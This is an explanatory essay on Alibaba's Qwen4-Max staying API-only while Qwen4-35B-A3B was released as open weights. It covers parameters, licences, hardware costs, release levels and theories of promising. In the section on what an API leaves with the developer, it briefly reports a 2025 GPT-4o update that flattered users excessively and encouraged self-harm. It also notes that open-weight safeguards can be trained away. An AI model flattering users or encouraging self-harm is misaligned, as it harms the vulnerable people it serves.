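# Openness promises when an AI lab keeps its flagship closed and releases smaller models

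## The Qwen4 release and the terms needed to discuss it

Some AI companies sell access to their most capable model and promise to let the public download smaller ones. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, made such a promise on 16 November 2026. That day its Qwen team, which develops the Qwen family of models, launched Qwen4-Max as a paid service and said it would open-source smaller Qwen4 models, without giving sizes or dates. On 4 December, Alibaba released the first of the smaller models, Qwen4-35B-A3B, for anyone to download.

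### The launch and the promise

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November. On 16 November it made the model generally available through QwenCloud, its cloud service for developers, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, gives the price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. People who don't write software can use the model in Alibaba's apps, including Qwen Studio and QwenWork, but nobody outside Alibaba can download it.

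The Qwen team promised smaller models in the last paragraph of the launch post. The fullest account of that post is in Korean, by Park Jeong-hwan (박정환, 2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, on a forum for Korean users of the programming library PyTorch. In Park's translation, the team called Max only the first glimpse of Qwen4 and wrote that smaller models, from the same lineage and trained with the same generation of techniques, were "to be released as open source" (translated from the Korean). Park noted that the post gave neither sizes nor a date for these models, and did not mention releasing Qwen4-Max itself. On 17 November, Park found nothing from Qwen4 on the team's page on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish models.

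A Chinese version of the promise gives slightly more detail. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, a short news item from the day of the launch, says Alibaba would open-source the "small and medium-sized" models of the series 陆续, "one after another". The outlet reported this as something it had learned, not as a quotation, so we can't infer much from the exact words. Still, both versions use the plural, and the Chinese one describes a series of releases spread over time. "Medium-sized" could also cover a wide range of sizes when the largest model is as big as Qwen4-Max.

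### The first download

Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart. Developers, researchers and businesses anywhere may download, run and commercially use it for free, according to the company announcement in 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*. The model takes text, images and video and can handle more than a million tokens at once, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reported. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reported that a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card, and 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) reported that the card needs 24 gigabytes of memory.

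As of 5 December, no other size had appeared. The only other recent upload on Qwen's model page was Qwen4-35B-A3B-FP8, which is the same model with its numbers stored in a more compact format. More open models in the series may well follow. Faisal (2026) reported in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* that the Qwen team says they are on the way.

| | Qwen4-Max | Qwen4-35B-A3B |
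|---|---|---|
| Release | 16 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
| Total parameters | 2.4 trillion | 35 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 71 billion | about 3 billion |
| Additional n-gram embeddings | 328 billion | about 20 billion |
| Access | Alibaba's API and apps | download |
| Licence for the weights | none, as Alibaba has not released them | Apache 2.0 |

### Weights and parameters

A language model is a long calculation that turns the text so far into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The pattern is called the architecture and takes a few pages to describe. The calculation also uses numbers called parameters, which start out random. Training adjusts them little by little to improve the predictions. If two models have the same architecture, differences in their quality come mostly from the values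 of their parameters.

The weights are the learned values, saved as files. "Weights" and "parameters" mean nearly the same thing, though people tend to say "parameters" when counting them and "weights" when talking about the files. Someone who has the weights and software that implements the architecture can run the model on their own machine and train it further to change how it behaves. A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer also publishes its training data and code.

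The parameter count roughly determines how much memory a model needs. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so Qwen4-35B-A3B's 35 billion parameters take up about 70 gigabytes. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, small enough for a 24-gigabyte card. Qwen4-Max at the same compression would still take up 1.2 terabytes, the memory of fifty such cards. If Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-Max, hardly anyone could run it at home, though a university or a company with its own servers might be able to.

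### Why each model has two sizes

Both Qwen4 models use a design called mixture-of-experts, so the table gives both a total and an active number of parameters. In an older, "dense" design, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of each layer into many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token.

For each token, a small component called the router computes a score for every expert in the layer. The model runs the experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. It then adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. If x is the numerical representation of the token, Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) the share that the router assigns to that expert, the result is

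y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts only. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, Faisal reported, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one further expert, shared by all tokens, always runs. Eight out of 256 is about 3 percent, yet around 9 percent of the model's parameters are active for a given token, because some parts of the model, including the shared expert, work on every token.

Total parameters largely determine how much memory a model needs, since any expert might be used for the next token. Active parameters largely determine how much computation each token requires. The open model's name, Qwen4-35B-A3B, gives both counts, with 35 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active. Qwen4-Max has almost 70 times as many total parameters but only about 24 times as many active ones, so the size difference between the two models depends on which count is used.

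The Hugging Face page for Qwen's model card lists 57 billion parameters for the small model, not 35 billion. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* attributes about 20 billion of the difference to n-gram embeddings and 2 billion to a module that predicts several tokens at a time. N-gram embeddings are a large table in which the model looks up short runs of tokens. Lookups take very little computation, so the table adds capacity with almost no loss of speed. Qwen4-Max has one too, with 328 billion parameters on top of its 2.4 trillion. Faisal also gives 3.8 billion active parameters for the small model, while Alibaba's name for it gives 3 billion. None of this is sinister, but a promise of "smaller models" that doesn't specify a size leaves the developer a lot of room, and even the size in a model's name is rounded and depends on what the developer chose to count.

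### Flagship, smaller variant and generation

A flagship is the most capable model a lab offers in a generation. Qwen4's flagship is Qwen4-Max. Journalists also use the word for the largest model a lab has released openly, which can be a different model. A smaller variant, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, is a less capable model of the same generation, usually with far fewer parameters.

"Generation" is hard to define precisely, but the two Qwen4 models share much of their design. In most language models, each token's representation draws on all the tokens before it through attention, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. According to Park, Qwen4-Max reduces that computation in two ways. Three of every four layers use linear attention, which compresses the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, and the fourth uses sparse attention, which selects only the relevant blocks of that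 text. TechNode reported that Qwen4-35B-A3B also combines linear and sparse attention, and it has the n-gram embeddings as well.

But Alibaba had already released an open model with this architecture in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026). In *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, Constantin identified the design of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, as that of Qwen4. If architecture defined a generation, Alibaba would have opened a mid-sized Qwen4 model three months before promising any. It seems better to define a generation as a numbered set of models that a lab releases under one name, since a promise about "Qwen4" covers the models that carry that label.

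### API access, open weights and licences

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. A customer's program sends a prompt over the internet to Alibaba's servers, which run Qwen4-Max and send back the answer. The customer never receives the weights. Apps such as Qwen Studio give people the same kind of access through a chat window. A model is API-only if users can reach it only in these ways, on servers that its developer controls or authorises.

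A lab can sell API access to a model and also release its weights. Alibaba (2026) launched the previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, through an API in August and scheduled the weights for the following week. This is a staged release, in which a model becomes available in steps, often by API first and as a download later. API-only status can therefore be temporary. Qwen4-Max was API-only on 5 December, but it may no longer be by March.

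People who download a model's weights also need permission to use them, which comes from the licence, the legal terms under which the developer publishes the model. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses Apache 2.0, a standard software licence and one of the most permissive, so people may modify the model and build commercial products on it. In August, Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for a 27-billion-parameter model but wrote a more restrictive licence for Qwen3.8-Max. According to a report on both licences by the technology news site eWeek, a business that sells the larger model as a service, or sells an AI work assistant, needs a separate licence from Alibaba once its revenue passes $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. Both models are open-weight, and a startup could treat them as equivalent, but a large cloud provider would need the separate licence to sell Qwen3.8-Max as a service.

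Alibaba uses the term "open source" (开源 in Chinese). Strictly, open-source AI requires not only released weights but also the freedom to use and modify the model, and information about its data and code. Labs often use the term when they release only the weights. The safest reading of the November promise is therefore that Alibaba committed to releasing weights, on terms it had not yet specified.

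### Three questions about the case

People who argue over whether Alibaba is still "open" are often arguing about different things. It helps to take them separately.

1. **Did Alibaba do what it said about smaller models?** This is a matter of comparing the words of 16 November with the files on Hugging Face. The words are in the plural and have no deadline, and so far there is one model. Whether one is enough, and how long a lab can take over the rest before the promise counts as broken, depends on how one reads a promise of this kind.

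2. **Had Alibaba committed itself to more than that?** The launch post contains no undertaking to release Qwen4-Max, so if there was one, it must come from somewhere else, such as an earlier statement about openness in general. Some of the surprise in November came from past practice. Stan contrasted the closed weights of Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships", but that plural is too generous. Qwen3.8-Max was the first model of the Max tier with downloadable weights, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted in August, so the custom was one model old when Alibaba departed from it. A custom can raise expectations without being a promise, and someone who had planned around the weights of the next Max model may feel let down even if Alibaba never said they would come.

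3. **Does a smaller model serve the purpose of openness?** Alibaba could keep its word to the letter and the answer might still be no. Equally, it could fall short of its word and leave most users with everything they needed. The answer turns on what people want weights for, and on how much of what Qwen4-Max can do survives in a model with about a seventieth of its parameters.

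## What downloadable weights allow that an API does not

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes. It could pay for Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's API, which would send every note to Alibaba's servers. Or it could download Qwen4-35B-A3B and run it on a computer in its own building, and Alibaba would never learn that the hospital uses the model. The hospital might reasonably prefer Qwen4-Max anyway because it is more capable, but most of the reasons people want weights depend on who holds the copy of the model.

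### What people can do with weights

People who run a model themselves can keep their data private, but how private depends on whose computer they use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes running a model on local hardware from running it on a rented cloud machine. A hospital that rents gives up some privacy because its patient notes sit on a cloud company's computers, though it can still choose the company and the country.

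Weights also let people fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it gets better at a particular job. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the examples of minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Adjusting every weight is expensive. By Solaiman and colleagues' figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes of memory to load at its original precision and 3.25 terabytes to fine-tune in full. Many people therefore use a cheaper method called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

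W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is a small number. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Qwen4-35B-A3B may offer another way to do this, through its n-gram table, where it looks up short runs of tokens. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B*, suggests training only that table, for example to teach the model a company's new returns policy. This might not work very well. In a study Kellogg cites of a related model, updating only the table preserved more of the model's maths and coding ability than LoRA did, but the model learned less of the new material. Still, anyone who has downloaded the model can try it without asking Alibaba.

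Researchers also want weights so that they can read every number the model computes on the way to an answer, and switch parts of it off to see what changes. Qwen4's n-gram table follows a DeepSeek design called Engram. DeepSeek's researchers muted the table in one of their own models after training and reran the same benchmarks. Kellogg reports that the model lost 56 to 71 percent of its score on tests of factual recall but only 7 to 19 percent on reading comprehension, which suggests that the table held a lot of the facts. Anyone can now repeat the experiment on Qwen4-35B-A3B, whereas Qwen4-Max customers can run the benchmarks but can't mute the table.

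Outsiders have also used downloadable weights for safety research. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits DeepSeek's release of its R1 model with enabling independent work on a model close to the frontier.

A downloaded model also keeps working, unchanged, after its developer retires it. A scientist who published a result based on an API-only model may find a year later that nobody can repeat it because the developer has switched the model off. This gives scientists a reason to prefer open weights, and to some extent they do use them. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for reported use of language models. Among articles from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44 percent used an open-weight family, and half of those used Qwen.

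Dunivin doubts that a commitment to reproducibility explains this. The recent growth came from Chinese models, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. Researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight family. Cost, language and what colleagues use probably matter as well. The count is by model family, so some articles counted as open-weight may have used one of Qwen's closed models.

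Finally, if the licence allows, other companies can host a model with public weights and sell access to it. This may be the most important use for a model the size of Qwen4-Max.

### What an API leaves with the developer

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer sees the requests. It can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, limit how much anyone uses the model, and refuse service. It also sets the price. If Alibaba doubled the price of Qwen4-Max tomorrow, customers could pay or switch models, but no other company could sell them Qwen4-Max without Alibaba's agreement.

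The developer can also change a model served through an API, which is sometimes good for everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse that release.

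The hospital might see this as an argument for the API, because someone else buys the hardware, keeps it running and fixes the faults. With its own copy, the hospital would have to notice that a fix existed and install it. But the API also lets Alibaba replace a version that works well. If the hospital had spent months checking Qwen4-Max's summaries, it would have to check them again whenever Alibaba changed the model, and it might not know about a change that Alibaba didn't announce.

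### Why a lab cannot take weights back

Weights are ordinary files, and anyone who downloads them has a complete working copy of the model that runs without an internet connection. If Alibaba deleted Qwen4-35B-A3B from Hugging Face, new users would have more trouble finding it, and Bengio and colleagues think such removal is a significant barrier to casual misuse. But people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies and could upload them elsewhere.

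The copyright permission in Apache 2.0 is perpetual and irrevocable. Alibaba could publish the next version on stricter terms, but it couldn't withdraw that permission from people who follow the current version's terms.

This permanence is why some researchers want labs to be more careful about releasing weights, since users can also train away a model's safeguards. A lab that has only promised a release can change its mind and lose nothing but some goodwill, whereas it can't take back weights it has already uploaded. The hospital can therefore make long-term plans around Qwen4-35B-A3B that it can't make around the other small models Alibaba has promised, however sincere the promise.

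### From fully closed to fully open

Bengio and colleagues list seven arrangements between a secret model and one whose every component is public. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had earlier sorted the options into six levels, based on releases between 2018 and 2022. The two scales mostly match.

| Level in Bengio and colleagues | What outsiders can do | Example | Nearest level in Solaiman |
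|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Fully closed |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a particular app or site | Midjourney v7 | Hosted access |
| API access to the model | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Cloud-based or API access |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also customise the model through the API | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Cloud-based or API access |
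| Open-weight | Download and run the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Downloadable |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and reuse the data and code, within limits | BLOOM (BigScience) | Fully open |
| Fully open | Use, modify and share everything | GPT-J (EleutherAI), Solaiman's example | Fully open |

The scales differ on BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built together. Solaiman counted it as fully open because its makers published all the components. Bengio and colleagues put it one step lower because its licence restricts how people may use those components.

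Solaiman's remaining level, between fully closed and hosted access, is staged release. It fits awkwardly on the scale because it describes movement along the scale. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while studying how people might misuse the model. A lab can also abandon its release schedule or lose control of it. In 2022, Stability AI began offering its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

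Qwen4-Max is at the API level and Qwen4-35B-A3B is at the open-weight level. Large companies were dividing their models this way well before Alibaba did. Solaiman found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had generally been released more openly, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. The small open model of 2026 is about six times that size, so the size considered small has grown along with models in general.

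### Two borderline cases

A model with a fine-tuning API is still API-only. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a custom version on its own servers, and the customer uses that version through the API. This might be enough for the hospital if it only wanted summaries in its house style. But the developer can inspect or reject the examples, charge more for the custom version, and shut it down when the underlying model is retired. The hospital can't take the custom version elsewhere, even though it supplied the training examples.

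A developer gives up some control by offering a fine-tuning API. Casper and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers used these APIs to bring out harmful behaviour in closed models. But fine-tuning access only expands what customers can have the developer's servers do.

If a lab gives its weights only to approved researchers, they can run the model privately, examine its internals and keep a copy, but the hospital can do none of these things. The model isn't open-weight because the public can't download it, and releasing it this way wouldn't keep a promise to open-source it.

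Releasing weights only to approved researchers is still much closer to an open release than to an API when it comes to recall. The lab can stop sending out copies but can't be sure of getting back the ones it has sent. Solaiman considers approval lists an unreliable technical barrier for downloadable models, because researchers share things with colleagues and a lab can't fully monitor who lends a password or forwards the files. The lists still deter some people. A lab that wants outside scrutiny and accepts some risk of a leak could sensibly choose this option, but it should call it research access.

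### Open source and the licence

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself, which some open-source advocates thought too lenient.

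The code and data information let people investigate how a model came to be the way it is. If Qwen4-35B-A3B does well on a coding benchmark, someone with the weights can confirm the score, but they would need to know what the model was trained on to find out whether that material included the benchmark's answers.

Qwen4-35B-A3B falls short of the definition. Its licence gives people all the freedoms they need, but Alibaba released neither its training data nor its training code, as Faisal reported. BLOOM's data and code are published, but its licence restricts use. Meta's Llama models have restrictive licences and come without training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that the phrase "open source" often overstates how transparent such releases are. The label can also have legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act exempts some openly licensed models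 from part of its requirements.

For many users, the licence matters more than the missing code. Apache 2.0 has few conditions. People who pass the model on must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. Other licences restrict particular uses, such as military ones, or particular businesses, as Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max does with its $50 million revenue threshold for companies that sell the model as a service. That restriction wouldn't affect the hospital, which doesn't sell such a service, but it would affect a large cloud company.

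Developers can't always enforce these terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. A limit on commercial hosting is probably easier to enforce, since a cloud company has to advertise what it sells and wants to avoid being sued.

### How much memory the weights need

Having permission to run a model is no use without a computer that can hold it. Solaiman and colleagues separate the two by calling a model "available" once its developer has released it, and "accessible" to the people who have the means to use it. The memory for the weights alone is easy to work out:

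memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The headline sizes of the two Qwen4 models leave out their n-gram tables, which also need memory. Kellogg puts the small model's table at 20.5 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the table adds about 10.3 gigabytes to the memory the main model needs.

| | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
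| Qwen4-35B-A3B, main model | 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, n-gram table | 20.5 billion | 41 GB | 20.5 GB | 10.3 GB |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B, multi-token component | 2 billion | 4 GB | 2 GB | 1 GB |
| Qwen4-Max, main model | 2.4 trillion | 4.8 TB | 2.4 TB | 1.2 TB |
| Qwen4-Max, n-gram table | 328 billion | 656 GB | 328 GB | 164 GB |

At 4 bits, the whole small model takes up almost 29 gigabytes, which is too much for a 24-gigabyte graphics card. It can still run on one because the n-gram table doesn't have to be on the card. At each token, the model uses the last two tokens to pick eight rows of the table and the last three to pick another eight. Each row holds 128 numbers of two bytes each, so the model fetches 16 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token. This is so little data that the table can be kept in the computer's ordinary memory or even on its solid-state drive. Kellogg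 notes that vLLM, a popular program for running models, starts fetching the rows while the card is still working on the model's first layer.

In practice, the fit is still tight. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, lists its 4-bit versions at 20.5 to 24.7 gigabytes with the table on disk. The files are larger than 17.5 gigabytes because they include the multi-token component and average more than 4 bits per parameter. The model also needs working memory for the text it is reading, so a user with a 24-gigabyte card needs one of the smaller files and probably won't get near the million-token limit. Unsloth suggests a 3-bit version for devices with 18 gigabytes, though heavier compression can make the answers worse.

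So a hobbyist with a good gaming computer could run Qwen4-35B-A3B, and the hospital certainly could. Qwen4-Max would need much more hardware, even if Alibaba released it. As a rule of thumb, Solaiman and colleagues add about 20 percent to the size of the weights to estimate the memory a model needs while running, so 1.2 terabytes of weights would need 1.44 terabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, a graphics processor for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory and cost around $32,000 in early 2025. Eleven of them would hold the model, for about $350,000 before servers, electricity and staff. This estimate assumes 4-bit weights, with the n-gram table in ordinary memory. A large university or a mid-sized company could afford this, or could rent the machines by the hour.

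### Why very large weights matter to people who cannot run them

Even if only a few hundred organisations can use the weights of a model like Qwen4-Max directly, the rest of us can benefit from what those organisations do with them.

If several companies host the same model, customers can choose between them. The hospital could pick a host in its own country that promised not to store its notes. If that host raised its prices or shut down, the hospital could move to another and keep the model it had spent months checking. It would still be using an API, and the host could still read its requests, but no single company could take the model away. Even customers who stay with the original developer may get better terms because they can leave.

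Competing hosts can push the price of an open-weight model down towards the cost of the hardware and electricity, but that cost may be high for a large model. In a comparison from early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues listed access to the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at $5 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15.

People with large computers can also use a large model to train smaller ones that imitate its outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek published distilled versions of R1, including one with 8 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer. Developers can distil a model through its API, but the API's owner can forbid it or cut them off, and often provides only the finished text. Someone with the weights can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which provides much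 more information for training the smaller model.

Most of these benefits depend on the licence, and more so for larger models. If Alibaba had restricted hosting of Qwen4-35B-A3B, most users could have run it themselves. When a model needs a third of a million dollars' worth of processors, most people can use it only through a hosting company, and a licence like that of Qwen3.8-Max requires the biggest hosts to reach an agreement with Alibaba first. Smaller hosts could still offer the model, so the restriction wouldn't eliminate competition. But a promise to release a flagship's weights could be worth much less than it sounds if the lab hasn't said who may host the model.

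## How to read a promise to release weights

When Alibaba said in November that it would open-source smaller Qwen4 models, it gave no sizes, dates or licence. Labs are often this vague. People who agree on what a lab has released can still disagree about whether it kept its word, because they differ on whether its statement was a promise or only a plan.

### Four kinds of statement

If a lab's chief executive says of its next model, "The weights will be out by June," she could be guessing, describing the current plan or giving her word. Philosophers of language call what a speaker does with a sentence its force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future." Nobody can tell from the words alone whether this is a forecast or a manager's order.

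Statements about releasing weights come in four kinds:

- A **prediction** gives the speaker's belief about what will happen. Outsiders can make one as easily as the lab can.
- A **statement of intention** tells people that the lab hopes or plans to release weights, without undertaking to do so.
- A **specific promise** undertakes to release a named model or class of models, with or without a date.
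- A **general commitment** declares support for openness but names no model and no date.

A headline that a lab has "announced" open weights leaves it unclear whether the lab promised anything. The philosopher John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* points out that announcing is only a way of doing something else, such as making a promise, giving an order or reporting a fact.

Searle borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to show how a promise differs from a prediction. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. Suppose both lists say "bacon", but the man has bought pork chops. The detective can correct his mistake by crossing out "bacon", but the shopper can't fix his by editing his list. A prediction is like the detective's list, and a promise is like the shopper's. If a lab misses a June release date, changing "June" to "later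 this year" on its website corrects a prediction but doesn't repair a broken promise.

### What makes a statement a promise

In an earlier essay, *What Is a Speech Act?*, Searle set out what it takes to promise. Leaving aside ordinary requirements, such as that both people understand the language and neither is joking, a speaker sincerely promises something if:

1. she says that she herself will do it in the future;
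2. the hearer wants it done, and she believes so;
3. it isn't obvious to both of them that she would do it anyway;
4. she intends to do it;
5. she intends her words to put her under an obligation to do it; and
6. she intends the hearer to recognise her intention and her obligation from the conventional meaning of her words.

Searle called taking on an obligation the essential condition of a promise. His other conditions also help in reading labs' promises. People can promise only their own acts, so a lab can promise to apply for an export licence but not that the government will grant it. A promise to do what everyone already expects can also cause worry. Searle's example is a happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week. A lab that suddenly reaffirms its commitment to open source may worry its users in the same way.

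Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, compared what speakers owe after a prediction, a stated decision and a promise. Suppose someone organising a coach to a demonstration asks whether to keep you a seat. If you predict that you'll come, you should be sincere, have reasonable grounds, and warn her if it turns out that you won't. You owe her much the same if you tell her you have decided to come. But if you promise to come, a timely warning isn't enough, and you have to turn up. By the same reasoning, a lab that said it planned a spring release and openly cancelled it in February may have done all it owed, but not if it had promised the release.

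Speakers can also choose not to promise. Owens notes that someone can declare a firm intention, encourage the other person to rely on it, and add that he isn't promising. A lab can do this in one sentence: "We plan to release the weights, but we may change our minds."

It is harder to say what a lab owes if it leaves that sentence out. It may owe the release under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's "Principle F", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) gives in full. Roughly, the principle applies if the lab deliberately leads developers to expect a release, knows that they want to be sure of it, and speaks in order to assure them, and if both sides know all this. The lab must then release the weights unless the developers agree otherwise or it has some special justification, even if it never used the word "promise".

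Owens tests this view on a case from the legal scholar Charles Fried. A man sells a house but keeps the empty plot next door, and tells the buyer he intends to build his own home there. Years later he sells the plot to someone who builds a petrol station on it. Scanlon thinks the seller should have said at the time that he might change his mind. Owens finds it rather unfair to put the full burden of carrying out the plan on someone who never meant to bind himself and merely forgot the disclaimer.

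If a lab writes in a launch post, without qualification, that it will release a model, it seems fair to treat that as a promise. Owens may be right about a conversation between neighbours, but several people usually check a launch post, companies publish it partly to influence what developers do, and the lab could easily add a disclaimer.

This comes close to the view of another legal scholar, Patrick Atiyah, who held that people have promised whenever others can reasonably take them to be binding themselves. Owens rejects this because it would allow people to promise by accident. His example is a groom who believes he is at a rehearsal with a stand-in when the wedding is real. Still, outsiders can't find out what Alibaba's staff privately meant by a sentence, and different staff may have meant different things, so outsiders can only judge it by what a reasonable reader would take it to mean.

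### Why a substitute doesn't count

Philosophers also disagree about why promises bind. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes two broad approaches. In the first, promising is a social practice, and breaking a promise breaks its rules. In the second, breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

Owens offers a different explanation. He thinks people want the right to decide certain things for themselves, and a promise gives this right to the person it is made to. If you promise a friend a lift home and then learn that she needs the exercise, you still have to drive her if she wants the lift. Similarly, a lab might promise its flagship's weights and later conclude that a small model would suit most users better. It may well be right, but on Owens's account it has given away the right to decide, so it can't substitute the small model without asking.

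In practice, a lab can't ask to be let out of a promise to release weights, because no one can speak for the millions of people who might have wanted them. A lab that wants room to change its plans has to put the conditions into the promise at the start.

A lab that has often broken its promises is still bound by new ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the "profligate pal", who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. If promises bound people only by creating expectations, he would have no duty to keep it, which seems absurd. So it makes sense to judge such a lab by what it said, not by how many people believed it.

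### Cheap talk and credible commitment

Economists ask when anyone should believe such statements. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) define cheap talk as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages" that may change what the listener believes. They think it can still be worth believing. If two friends want to eat together and one says which restaurant she is going to, the other should believe her because she has no reason to lie.

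Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements about what someone will do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants people to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once people believe it, the speaker has a reason to carry it out. The restaurant message meets both tests.

Promises about weights may pass only one, or neither. Suppose that a lab promises a release, and developers then choose whether to build products on its models. These invented numbers show how much the lab gains in each case:

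| | Developers believe the lab and build | Developers don't believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, released | 5 | 0 |
| Small model, withheld | 4 | 1 |
| Flagship, released | 5 | 0 |
| Flagship, withheld | 8 | 3 |

If developers believe a lab's promise to release the small model, the lab does better by releasing it (5 against 4), so the promise is self-committing. But a lab that secretly planned to withhold the model would also want developers to believe the promise (4 against 1), so it isn't self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game with this structure, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together. The economist Robert Aumann argued that talk achieves nothing in that game, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal.

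With the flagship, the lab gains more by breaking its promise once developers have built on its models (8) than by keeping it (5). The promise fails both tests, and a sceptical developer should probably ignore it unless something else holds the lab to it. So the same promise from the same lab can be more credible for a small model than for a flagship. Real labs' gains are hard to estimate, and a lab that makes its money from cloud services or hardware might gain more by releasing its flagship.

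The numbers also leave out the lab's reputation. Thomas Schelling, who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people can gain by limiting their own options. Nobel Prize (2018) gives the examples of a general who burns the bridges behind his troops and a politician who makes public promises that would be embarrassing to break. Such tactics work if the commitment can't be undone, or if undoing it would badly hurt the person who made it. A public pledge to release weights has some force because breaking it would embarrass the lab, but it is a much weaker commitment than burning a bridge.

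Once a lab uploads a model's weights, it can't take back the copies that people have downloaded. Anyone can check that the files are there, so nobody has to take the lab's word for it. But the release commits the lab only for that model. After publishing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba was still free to keep Qwen4-Max closed.

A lab might bind itself this way because doing so is profitable. Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, studied a company with a new product that customers must spend money to adopt. Some customers stay away because they worry that the company will raise its price once they have adopted the product. If these setup costs are large, the company can earn more by committing itself to later competition. An AI lab could do this by releasing weights that other companies may host. A hospital that needs months to check a model would then have less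 to fear from a price rise. The argument is weaker for customers who can switch models in an afternoon, and it fails if the licence keeps rival hosts out.

Some evidence suggests that buyers discount promises when they have more reliable information. *Does cheap talk affect market outcomes* (2019) examined eBay listings from 2005 and 2006 in which sellers promised to donate to charity but buyers couldn't verify the donation. These listings were less likely to sell, but sold for higher prices when they did. Their sellers had lower ratings than those who made verifiable donations. Charity auctions are very different from AI models, but developers have a similar choice between waiting for a model that one lab has promised and downloading one that another lab has already released.

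### Five questions to ask

**Which model does it cover?** A promise is clearest when it names the model, because "smaller models" can be almost any size. When Alibaba launched Qwen3 in April 2025, it released the weights of eight models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters, according to Alibaba Cloud (2025). The largest was almost 400 times the size of the smallest, and either would count as "smaller" next to Qwen4-Max. A lab that promises "models", in the plural, has also committed to releasing at least two.

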